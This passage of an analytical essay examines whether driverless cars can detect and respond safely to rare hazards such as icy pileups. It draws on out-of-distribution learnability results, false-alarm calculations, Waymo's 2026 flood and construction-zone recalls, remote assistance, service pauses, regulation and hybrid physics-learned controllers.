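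That alarm is quick and correct, but it starts only when the car brakes harder than the ice allows. A car that drives up to the rise at a steady speed gets no alarm, and may not brake hard until it detects the wreckage, which is too late.

The same comparison works for other vehicles. If a car slides across its lane, its path soon differs from any forecast that it would follow the road, and a monitor can flag the difference even if it has never encountered a slide.

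Another kind of check is for the software to pass an image to a vision-language model, or a written list of the objects in it to a language model, and ask whether anything makes normal driving unsafe. The model has a good chance of recognising a pileup even if the driving data contain none, because people have written about and photographed many pileups. It can also combine facts that mean little separately. If the thermometer reads −1°C, the road looks wet and a bridge is coming up, the model can infer that there may be ice.

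However, Waymo found that such models are too slow for real-time control. A slow check can still be useful for conditions that last for minutes, such as a freezing road. It can't confirm whether there is ice that isn't visible, so if it warns about every wet bridge on a cold night, most of its warnings will be false.

### What a detector can learn from familiar examples alone

Developers of a detector for unfamiliar scenes have many familiar examples but, almost by definition, few unfamiliar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible under certain conditions, but also found that some of these conditions may not hold in practice.

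Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set out more exactly which assumptions make such detection learnable. In their version of the problem, a learner receives only familiar examples, then has to sort a mixture of familiar and novel inputs with as few errors as possible.

If familiar and unfamiliar situations can produce the same input, no detector can tell them apart without error. Black ice is an extreme case. If icy and wet roads produce the same images with the same frequencies, a detector that raises an alarm for 5% of the icy-road images also raises one for 5% of the wet-road images, however much data it was trained on.

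Detection can be impossible even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and novel inputs could lie in those gaps, arbitrarily close to familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that, without further assumptions, no amount of data solves this problem.

The result changes if every novel input is at least some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept an input only when it is closer than τ to a training example, which no novel input can be. At first it also rejects many familiar inputs, but these errors gradually disappear as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained a similar result for groups that can lie close together, provided that they don't overlap and the probability of the inputs in one of them varies smoothly.

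Developers can fix in advance how many examples will be enough only if there is a limit on how widely familiar inputs can vary, and even then the number may be enormous. If 20 measurements describe a scene and each covers ten steps of size τ, the examples have to cover 10²⁰ combinations. Real traffic occupies only a small part of that space, which may be one reason detectors work better in practice than in the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the standard tests are well behaved.

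The theorems therefore don't establish premise 4. They allow for a detector that recognises a pileup, since a scene full of crashed vehicles may be far from ordinary traffic in a suitable network's features. They rule out a reliable camera-only detector for ice that looks like wet asphalt. Adding wheel-slip readings distinguishes the two surfaces, but only while the car is using enough grip for the difference to show.

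### Why a good detector can stop the car too often

A monitor must also recognize ordinary driving as familiar, and ordinary driving is far more common than dangerous surprises. Suppose a dangerous surprise happens once every million miles, as in Koopman's two imagined worlds, and the monitor checks the scene once a second and catches 99% of the surprises. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a million miles takes about 120 million seconds.

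If p is the chance of a surprise in a given second, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

| False alarms per check | Driving time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1 in 121,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28 hours | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2,800 hours | 1 in 13 |

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would look excellent in most tests of image recognition, but it would stop a taxi about three times an hour. Even at 1 in 100,000, a fleet of 3,800 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make about 1,400 unnecessary stops daily. (In practice false alarms cluster, because a scene that triggers one usually lasts for several seconds. The fleet would make fewer separate stops, but they would last longer.)

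Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also means missing more real surprises. A second, slower check can help, but only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first. If it filters out 99% of the first monitor's false alarms, it reduces a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

The car's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Slowing down a little unnecessarily does far less harm than stopping unnecessarily, so a car can slow down on much weaker evidence. Bad weather also changes how often alarms are correct. If surprises are a hundred times as common in a blizzard, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 will be correct in about 1 in 13 of its alarms, compared with 1 in 1,200 in ordinary conditions. But the monitor may also flag falling snow as unfamiliar, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

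### Waymo's cars in floodwater

A camera image of a road covered in floodwater or black ice shows the surface, but not how deep the water is or how much grip the road has. Waymo's trouble with floods in 2026 is therefore useful evidence, although none of it involved ice.

On 20 April an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Claims Journal (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the water swept the car into a creek. In the recall notice it submitted to NHTSA in May, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

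By that account, the car detected the hazard and then responded badly. More novelty detection would not have fixed this, because the software had already detected the hazard. The notice doesn't give the software's depth estimate or confidence level, so "potentially" could mean anything from a slight suspicion to near certainty.

The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had no permanent fix, and in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report with one. In the meantime, Waymo had changed its maps and restricted driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These measures kept cars away from predicted floods, but in an unpredicted flood the outcome still depended on how the car responded to the water.

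Atlanta had such a flood on 20 May. Waymo told AJC (2026) that the roads had flooded before any flash flood advisory was issued, and that weather service alerts were only one of the inputs it monitored. One car had to be recovered, and water held up "a handful" of others.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was a passenger in a Waymo that got stuck three times. The car first pulled over into a flooded car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, although other cars were moving more easily in the left. Knudsen was surprised that the car "was not able to sense the water that was ahead".

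She may be right, since entering at normal speed suggests that the software missed the water. But the software could also have detected the water and classified it as shallow, and a passenger can't tell which happened. The San Antonio car had driven on after detecting water. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of another Waymo in Atlanta standing in water almost up to its headlights.

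In San Francisco on 18 November, the problem was often the reverse. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes, which the person who filmed it said was the shallowest. One rider reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. The mayor counted at least five stranded Waymos, according to *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026). Staff needed half an hour to move one of them remotely to the right-hand lane.

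The car on Oak Street evidently detected a problem, since it stopped. However, it didn't have a good estimate of which lane was shallow enough to use, and it didn't choose a good place to wait. Other drivers were getting through, which is useful evidence about depth, but the cars in Atlanta and San Francisco both seem to have made poor use of it.

Waymo's cars went from driving into water in spring to stopping for it in autumn, as one would expect if Waymo had made them more sensitive to floods and accepted more false alarms. This explanation is a guess, because the cities, roads and storms were also different, and the reports don't establish how the software had changed. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) concludes that the problem may be more complicated than it appears. That seems fair, because a car can miss the water, misjudge its depth,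 or stop in the wrong place.

### Waymo's cars in construction zones

The other sequence began in Phoenix, where one Waymo on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo's explanation, in its chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is that the cars "did not recognize" the signs.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. In the same NHTSA filing, Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

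The "and/or" leaves open whether the car recognised the situation, which is the question that matters most for premise 4. A car that mistook the cones for roadside clutter didn't recognise it, while a car that identified the closure but steered between the cones to avoid a vehicle did, and weighed the risks badly. Better detection would help only in the first case. Either explanation could fit the account of Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May, who told CBS News that the car sped up despite signs, lights and police in the distance.

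Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips on 19 May. It decided on a recall on 8 June, covering 3,871 vehicles, and began updating their software on 16 June. The update both improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards, so we can't tell from it which fault caused the incursions. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This is sensible even though the detection is uncertain, because slowing down unnecessarily only delays the trip a little, while missing a real construction zone could kill a road worker. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

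On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo also withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in other states.

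The new incursions came after Waymo had changed both recognition and priorities, so either at least one of those was still inadequate or the cars encountered a variant that neither change covered. Neither the regulator's statement nor Waymo's reply identifies the cause. The recall figures don't identify it either, because they show how many cars had the software, not how many closures those cars handled correctly. Without the number of closures, nobody outside the company can calculate how often the cars failed.

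Two other cases are clearer. In its December 2025 recall notice (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo described cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then set off before the lights went out. Those cars had recognised that they should stop, at least at first. Denver7 reports that a Denver city official described a Waymo that treated a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road. If he was right, the car detected the sign but misinterpreted it.

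### Whether the software understands context

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks driverless cars are safer than human drivers but have a weakness in cases like these. He said a car can identify everything on the road and make sophisticated judgments about it, but "many times, it can't understand context" (WFTV, 2026). In the same report, Koopman called the incidents concerning and welcomed the freeway order as firmer than earlier action.

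The patrol cars on Interstate 280 may be an example of what Riggs means. Slow cars with a free lane beside them are common on freeways, and overtaking them is usually right, but not when they are police cars deliberately holding everyone back. The Waymo could have detected every vehicle correctly and still acted badly, because the right action depended on what the officers were trying to do.

Potter reports that Waymo called the construction-zone encounters in November "largely isolated incidents" and said they involved no injuries or collisions. After the June recall, the company told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified regulators itself. Its broader defence is its safety record. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the cars make over half a million trips a week and that their crash rate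 per million miles is falling, according to the newspaper's own analysis of federal data.

This reply is strong against anyone who thinks the cars are generally unsafe, but weaker against Riggs, who accepts the safety record. A car can drive well on average and still fail in the few situations where the usual rule doesn't apply. The construction-zone incursions are also hard to call "isolated", given that there were six in Phoenix in April, seven in the Bay Area on one day in May, and three more in November after a recall.

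Even so, "can't understand context" may be an overstatement. If a wrong priority caused the May incursions, engineers can correct it like any other setting. People also misread temporary road layouts, and Waymo is using a vision-language model to try to supply the background knowledge that Riggs finds missing. Tests would settle the dispute more easily than more anecdotes would. Engineers could show the software pairs of scenes with nearly the same arrangement of vehicles, such as two slow cars side by side and two patrol cars holding back traffic, and measure how often it responds differently when it should.

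### How early the alarm has to come

Recognising an icy pileup only helps if the car does so in time to stop. At 100 km/h on ice with a μ of 0.09, the car has to start braking 437 metres before the wreckage, which only comes into view at the top of a rise 100 metres away. The car therefore has to detect the danger at least 337 metres before the top of the rise, about 12 seconds away at that speed, when the road ahead looks clear.

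A detector that recognises every pileup the instant it appears would still be 12 seconds too late for the car to stop on ice. It would help on a road with good grip, where the car could stop in time, and even on ice it could reduce the impact speed or warn the cars behind. A useful test of a monitor must therefore measure its warning time on each surface as well as its detection and false-alarm rates.

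To act early enough, the monitor has to respond to signs that come before the crash. Some of these are easy to detect, such as falling snow, freezing temperatures, or a recent slip by another car in the fleet on the same stretch of road. The car can respond to them without recognising that the situation is unfamiliar. A rule that limits speed in freezing weather would work even if the software could not recognise a pileup, although it would often slow the car unnecessarily.

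Premise 4 is too strong if it means that no car could recognise an icy pileup. A crash scene in plain view differs from normal traffic in ways that several kinds of monitor could detect, and the learnability theorems don't rule this out. The premise holds for black ice before the wheels begin to slip, and for wreckage that is still out of sight. In cases between these extremes, whether the car can recognise the danger depends on how well its monitors work in real snow, and Waymo's recall notices give neither detection rates nor false-alarm rates. The flooded roads and closed freeways are weak evidence about ice, but they show that a large, experienced company can take months to get a car to recognise a known hazard and respond to it properly, even when the hazard is in front of the car.

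## Stopping, remote help and limits on where the car may drive

A car that recognises a danger must still respond to it, and Premise 5 is that no default action is safe in an icy multi-car collision. The obvious default is to stop, which driverless cars already do when they can't continue a trip.

### Four choices on the ice

To bring a Level 4 car to a minimal risk condition (a stable stop), the software must first detect a reason to end the trip, such as a blocked sensor or weather outside the car's ODD. It then chooses a place to stop, plans a path there, and stops with the hazard lights on.

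How safe stopping is depends on where the car can stop. The remaining risk is close to zero in an empty parking space on a quiet street, but it may be high on a motorway. The car also has to reach the stopping place without hurting anyone. In 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition.

In the snow scene, a car doing 100 km/h has almost no choices left. In an easier version, the car has slowed to 45 km/h before the rise, the wreckage lies 100 metres beyond the rise, the friction coefficient (μ) is 0.1, and the software reacts in half a second. The car can then stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, continue slowly, or steer around the wreckage.

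To steer around it, the car has to move sideways and then straighten up. If it uses all its grip for this, the distance it covers while moving sideways by w is

d = 2v√(w / (μg))

For a 3.5-metre lane, that is 47 metres at 45 km/h, plus 6 metres of reaction distance. The table lists the requirements of all four choices.

| Choice | Grip | Sight | Space | Following traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 86 m with full braking | The wreckage, at least 86 m ahead | Its own lane | Has to stop as well |
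| Pull onto the shoulder | 95 m, with 90% of the grip for braking and the rest for steering | The edge of the road and anyone standing there | A shoulder clear of snowbanks and vehicles | Has to keep off the shoulder |
| Continue slowly | 70 m to slow to 20 km/h | A way through, and people on foot | A gap wider than the car | Has to slow to 20 km/h |
| Steer around | 53 m with no braking | Whatever is beside and behind the wreckage | A free lane | Has to leave that lane free |

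Stopping in the lane is the easiest option for the car, but it demands the most of the driver behind. The car stops 14 metres short of the wreckage. If a driver then comes over the rise at 60 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react, they need 167 metres to stop and hit the car at about 45 km/h.

Stopping on the shoulder gets the car out of the lane but leaves very little margin. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.09 instead of 0.1, the car needs about 105 metres to stop and ends up beside the wreckage, where people may be standing.

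If the car continues at 20 km/h instead of stopping, it is less likely to be hit from behind. A following driver doing 60 km/h needs a gap of only 80 metres to slow to the same speed, less than half the distance needed to stop. However, the car reaches the wreckage about five seconds after slowing down, so continuing works only if there is a way through.

Steering around the wreckage needs the shortest distance, but the car is still travelling at 45 km/h when it gets there, with no spare grip and people on foot behind the vehicles. If the lorry lies across both lanes, the car may have no free lane to steer into.

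At 100 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.09, the car needs 111 metres to change lanes and 437 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. It can't do either in the 100 metres it has.

So each action is safe in some pileups but not in all. A skilled planner could often pick the right one at 45 km/h, but it would need good estimates of grip, free space and how the traffic behind will behave. The default was meant to protect a car whose software cannot be trusted to make those judgements.

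### Advice from a distance

When the software can't resolve a situation, it can contact a person, which Waymo (2024) compared to phoning a friend. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the software continues to drive. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote agents don't watch the cars continuously. They answer specific requests, and the software can reject their suggestions.

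*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that only Tesla lets its remote staff take over a car and drive it, at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

Each company also said its software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this, because federal crash investigators found that a Waymo had passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that remote agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't steer the car directly. The school-bus case supports him, since the car acted on the agent's mistake.

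In an icy pileup, the more important limit is time. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Markey's office reports a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. A message to an American centre and back therefore takes about 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 8 metres. If the remote agent needs another five seconds to understand the scene and answer, the car travels a further 139 metres and would hit the wreckage before the answer arrived. A faster network would barely help, because most of the delay is the agent's thinking time.

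Remote staff can do more once a car has stopped. They can suggest a way out, talk to the passengers and coordinate with the emergency services. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into the front seat of a Waymo, then nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode took less than three minutes. That is quick for a city street, but on a motorway where a vehicle arrives every four seconds in each lane, 45 more would reach the stopped car's lane in three minutes.

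### The San Francisco power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose well above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park its cars or return them to their depots.

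In those eleven hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo says the count includes ordinary traffic jams and other delays, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

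The software therefore handled most of the intersections. The weak point was a safeguard that worked well as long as few cars used it at once. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. Suppose an agent takes 30 seconds to answer a request. If every car sends one request an hour at a random time, about 25 agents are busy on average. But if 829 cars send a request in the same minute, the last one waits about six minutes.

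City officials described more serious effects than Waymo did. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he had heard of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to demand their removal. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about the experience of emergency crews and mentioned two cars that crews had moved by hand.

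Experts told Axios they suspected that a loss of mobile phone coverage caused the delays. Waymo later attributed them to the number of requests. A winter storm could cause both problems. It could bring down power lines and phone masts, while ice could block sensors and make software across the fleet uncertain, leading to more requests.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars need fewer confirmations there. Engineers could mark an icy district in the same way, but that would usually give cars a reason to slow down or stop, rather than letting them proceed with more confidence as they do at dark signals.

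### Pausing the service

An operator can avoid all of these problems by not driving its cars in the weather that causes them. This restriction on the operational design domain (ODD) can cover a whole city, only fast roads, or certain hours.

An ice storm warning was due to take effect in Atlanta on Saturday 24 January 2026, with up to an inch of ice forecast. Officials had asked all drivers to stay off the roads after Saturday evening. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026) reported on the robotaxi companies' plans the day before the warning was due to begin. Waymo had made no changes by Friday afternoon, but said it would "adjust our operations accordingly". May Mobility, whose vans carried a standby operator, said it would suspend its service if necessary. These plans don't show how either company responded once the ice formed.

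The San Francisco storms of November 2026 are better documented. Engadget reported that Waymo paused its service on 18 November after flooded streets had stranded several cars. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company stopped again at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, this time before the storm, because of severe rain forecasts, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice. It had announced the decision on Sunday, after several days of talks with the mayor. In a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Waymo said that operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads.

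The second pause is a good example of prevention, but it depended on forecasters having predicted the storm days ahead and on cars having got stuck the week before.

### Driverless service as winter begins

Waymo's first public rides in Denver were on 1 September 2026, according to Blyn's *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (2026). Denver averages about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with under five inches in Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served (TNW, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*). Waymo did not say at the launch whether its Denver cars would drive in snow, and on 23 November the Los Angeles Times reported that the company was still testing in winter conditions. By 4 December, Waymo had more than 100 driverless taxis in Denver, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026).

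In October, Waymo began testing cars in Detroit with nobody in the driver's seat. WXYZ's *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* describes this as the next phase of testing as the company prepares for a public launch. In Fairbanks, Alaska, where it started heavy-snow tests in November, a specialist sits at the wheel, according to a Waymo statement in RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026).

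In Minneapolis the dispute is about whether the cars may be driverless at all. The city council voted 7–6 on 1 October to require a licensed person on board with access to the steering and brakes. Waymo called this a "de-facto ban", and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the requirement. FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto* reports that the council needed nine votes to override him. Neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study first. Mass Transit's *St. Paul City Council president seeks rules around Waymo* reports that the resolution proposing the study included winter operations, and that Waymo was still mapping the area with drivers.

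Tesla has demonstrated less winter driving. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports that the company announced this total on 2 December without saying whether it included supervised driving. Most of its robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida. About two dozen of its Cybercabs reached Detroit's roads in early November, with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) presents the coming winter as a test of the two companies' approaches, because Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo also uses radar and lidar. The comparison will be poor if one company keeps its cars off the road on days when the other drives.

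### Who sets the weather limits

In the European Union, the weather in which a car may drive is part of its official approval. TNW reports that Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 includes environmental limits in its definition of the operational design domain (ODD). When the car reaches the boundary of its ODD, it must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and reach a minimal risk condition.

This forces a company to state the system's limits before selling it, and lets an authority question them. It helps less when a car crosses a limit unexpectedly. If the road turns to ice just before the rise, the minimum risk manoeuvre will be one of the four choices above, and the regulation can't make any of them safe.

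Colorado leaves much more to the company. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that a 2017 state law prevents cities from regulating automated driving. Waymo's permit comes from the state's utilities commission, which had no application form for driverless cars and classed them as luxury limousines. A Denver official said the company ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe, and no public official assessed the claim. On that account, Waymo decides when there is too much snow to drive. State lawmakers told KUNC they were preparing new rules, including a clear way to ticket a car with no driver.

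California is stricter than Colorado. Its Department of Motor Vehicles approves each company's ODD, publishes a description of it, and can later narrow it, as it did with the freeway order in November. The utilities commission also requires companies applying to carry passengers in driverless cars to submit a map and statement of their approved ODD. In January the commission asked whether companies should file a new declaration when they change their ODD in ways that affect passenger safety plans. Waymo opposed this for established operators, arguing that they already have experience on the road.

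US federal rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. NHTSA oversaw the flooding recall, for example, only after a car had entered the water. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, including response times and agent training. The same software could therefore run under very different limits in Denver and Munich.

### The car that stays parked

A driverless car doesn't need to handle an icy pileup if it stays parked that day, and this is the best reply to the whole argument. Human drivers are also told to stay off the road in an ice storm, and an operator can keep its whole fleet parked with one instruction.

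Waymo has currently withdrawn its driverless cars from freeways in every state, so the freeway in the snow scene is outside their operational design domain (ODD) in any weather. The cars drive more slowly on city streets, which shortens their stopping distance. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car stops in about 63 metres from 40 km/h, compared with nearly 400 metres from 100 km/h.

Black ice under a clear forecast is the hardest case for a rule that parks the cars in bad weather. A bridge can freeze on a dry night when the roads around it don't. Suppose a city has ice on 10 of 100 winter days, and its forecast correctly warns of 9 of them but also gives a false warning on 9 of the other 90. The cars stay parked for 18 days, half of them unnecessarily, and still drive on one icy day. To avoid driving on that day too, the operator might have to park them whenever the temperature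 falls near freezing, which in Denver or Minneapolis could mean much of the winter. Limiting them to slow streets on such days would keep them in service, but they could still skid on ice.

If a storm arrives mid-trip, the car can finish the trip, look for somewhere to park, or stop where it is. The first two mean driving in weather that the ODD excludes, and if the storm catches many cars at once, they compete for the same parking places and remote agents. Waymo tells riders in a car that can't proceed to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, but they may decide to leave. On an icy motorway, a lorry might hit the stopped car if they stay, but people on foot have also died in pileups. A forecast a few hours ahead prevents most of these problems, but a sudden snow squall may leave only minutes to respond.

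Parking the cars also has drawbacks. Waymo itself says winter is "when riders need reliable transportation most". Even a long pause may be tolerable while driverless taxis are a small part of a city's transport. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its service there earlier in 2026 because of flooding and resumed it in September. A pause would be much harder on people who had given up their own cars and relied on the service to get to work or to hospital. Some of them would travel with human drivers instead, which would put them in more danger if the driverless cars are safer on those roads.

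Pausing service does the least harm in the worst storms. Officials in Atlanta and San Francisco had asked people to avoid travelling, so the pauses there prevented few trips that people should have made. Deciding whether to pause is harder on ordinary winter days with some ice, when most people still go to work.

The reply also works better for taxi fleets than for privately owned cars. A company can call back its taxis, but the owners of the roughly 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's investigation decide for themselves whether to drive in snow. A human supervises each of those cars but may have very little time to react.

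Staying parked is therefore a good way to reduce how often cars meet an icy pileup. It doesn't give a car a safe default once it is in one, so premise 5 still holds in a limited form. At low speed and with enough warning, one of the four actions will often work. On a fast icy road with traffic behind, the software has to choose among them, and there may be no good option left.

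## Adding physics and fixed rules to a learned driver

The argument's conclusion applies only to purely statistical control, so a developer can technically avoid it by adding a single equation or fixed rule that can override the model. Whether the resulting hybrid is safer on an icy road depends on what the added part does and what assumptions about the road it requires.

### Planning a few seconds ahead

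Many hybrid controllers use model predictive control (MPC), which chooses commands by predicting their results.

1. The controller measures the car's current state x₀, such as its position in the lane, heading, speed and distance from the vehicle ahead.
2. For a possible sequence of steering and braking commands u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, it predicts each following state with a model f of the car: xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).
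3. It adds up a cost for the whole sequence, which is higher if the car strays from the lane centre, misses its target speed or moves jerkily.
4. It searches for the cheapest sequence that breaks no constraint. One constraint may be the friction circle, which limits braking and steering combined.
5. It carries out only the first command, measures the new state and starts again.

The controller in *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats these steps 20 times a second. Each prediction starts from a fresh measurement, which keeps small errors in f from building up. A large error in grip does more harm, because a controller that uses the grip of dry asphalt on ice brakes too late. By the time the measurements show the error, there may be no safe sequence left.

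MPC doesn't require learning, but engineers can combine it with learned components. A network can correct or replace the model f, or a safety filter can adjust the path that a learned planner proposes. A learned system can also do all the normal driving, with a simple backup controller taking over when a check fails.

### Learning how a car moves on ice

A learned correction keeps the equations and adds the output of a network g:

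f(x, u) = physics(x, u) + g(x, u)

Engineers train g on the difference between the motion the equations predict and the motion they recorded. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the controller that completed most of the icy circuit was trained on a model of this kind. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) applies the idea to steering, with a basic controller that uses a very simple tyre model. The tests covered seven manoeuvres with four simulated vehicles. Three of the manoeuvres were also tested on snow with a friction coefficient (μ) of about 0.3, more than three times what Navin and colleagues measured on bare ice.

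In an experiment published in 2019, Stanford researchers went further and replaced the equations with a network. According to Stanford University's *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions*, they combined 200,000 trajectories calculated from physics with recordings of real driving at Thunderhill Raceway in California and on an icy test track near the Arctic Circle.

The network received a short history of the car's motion and commands. This history contains information about grip, because a car turns less on ice than on asphalt for the same steering. The network made suitable predictions for both surfaces without a separate estimate of μ. It also had less opportunity to copy a driver's last action, because it was trained to predict the car's motion rather than the driver's actions.

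The team first tested a conventional controller, which used equations and preset information about the track and its conditions. Over ten trials at Thunderhill, its lap times were comparable to those of a skilled amateur racing driver. They then put the network into an autonomous Volkswagen GTI, which performed about as well as it had with the conventional controller. In simulation, the network did better than the equations at both high and low friction, and especially well when the two were mixed.

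Spielberg (2022), in *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*, explains that the physical model performed worst on the combined data, where it used one average set of parameters for ice and asphalt. This put the model at a disadvantage, because the average describes neither surface. The result shows that a network can adapt to the surface, but a physical model with a good estimate of μ might have adapted too.

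Spielberg, the experiment's lead author, later used a network as the model f in MPC and reported driving on ice to within 20 centimetres. Spielberg's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling* (2021), reports that this controller matched or beat MPC with a physical model tuned to each test track. One serious weakness it identifies is that the network's predictions include no measure of uncertainty, even where it has no training data, so MPC acts on them as if they were correct. Spielberg therefore trained a network to estimate how uncertain the predictions are, so that the car can avoid manoeuvres with unpredictable results.

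The Stanford researchers stressed that their network did not perform well in conditions it had not been trained on. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to drive on ice from a modest amount of real driving, and it also supports the weaker version of premise 1.

### Drifting full-size cars

Much of the newer work concerns drifting, in which the driver deliberately makes the rear tyres slide and steers into the slide to keep control. The same skill could help a car recover when ice or a collision makes its rear swing round.

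*One Model to Drift Them All* (Djeumou, Lew and colleagues, 2025) kept the equations but used a diffusion model to supply their parameters. As the car drives, the model generates likely values from the latest measurements for the MPC to use. With a single diffusion model, the controller drifted both a Toyota Supra and a Lexus LC 500, with different tyres and in varying road conditions. The model matched others built for one task and outperformed them in conditions that were new to those models. *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used physics only in training. Its controller was trained in a simulator that combined physical constraints with a network fitted to real driving, then drove a Supra and an LC 500 without further training.

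*Drifting in the Future* (Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a production Mercedes-AMG that drifted in figures of eight, without a learned controller, on a surface that was partly wet, partly damp and partly dry. The engine took about 280 milliseconds to deliver the commanded torque, so the researchers added a physical model that predicts the car's state 170 milliseconds ahead. Without such a prediction, delays of more than 95 milliseconds caused catastrophic oscillations in simulation. The car stayed within 1.1 metres of its path, which is excellent for drifting, but a car usually has less room than that on each side of its lane.

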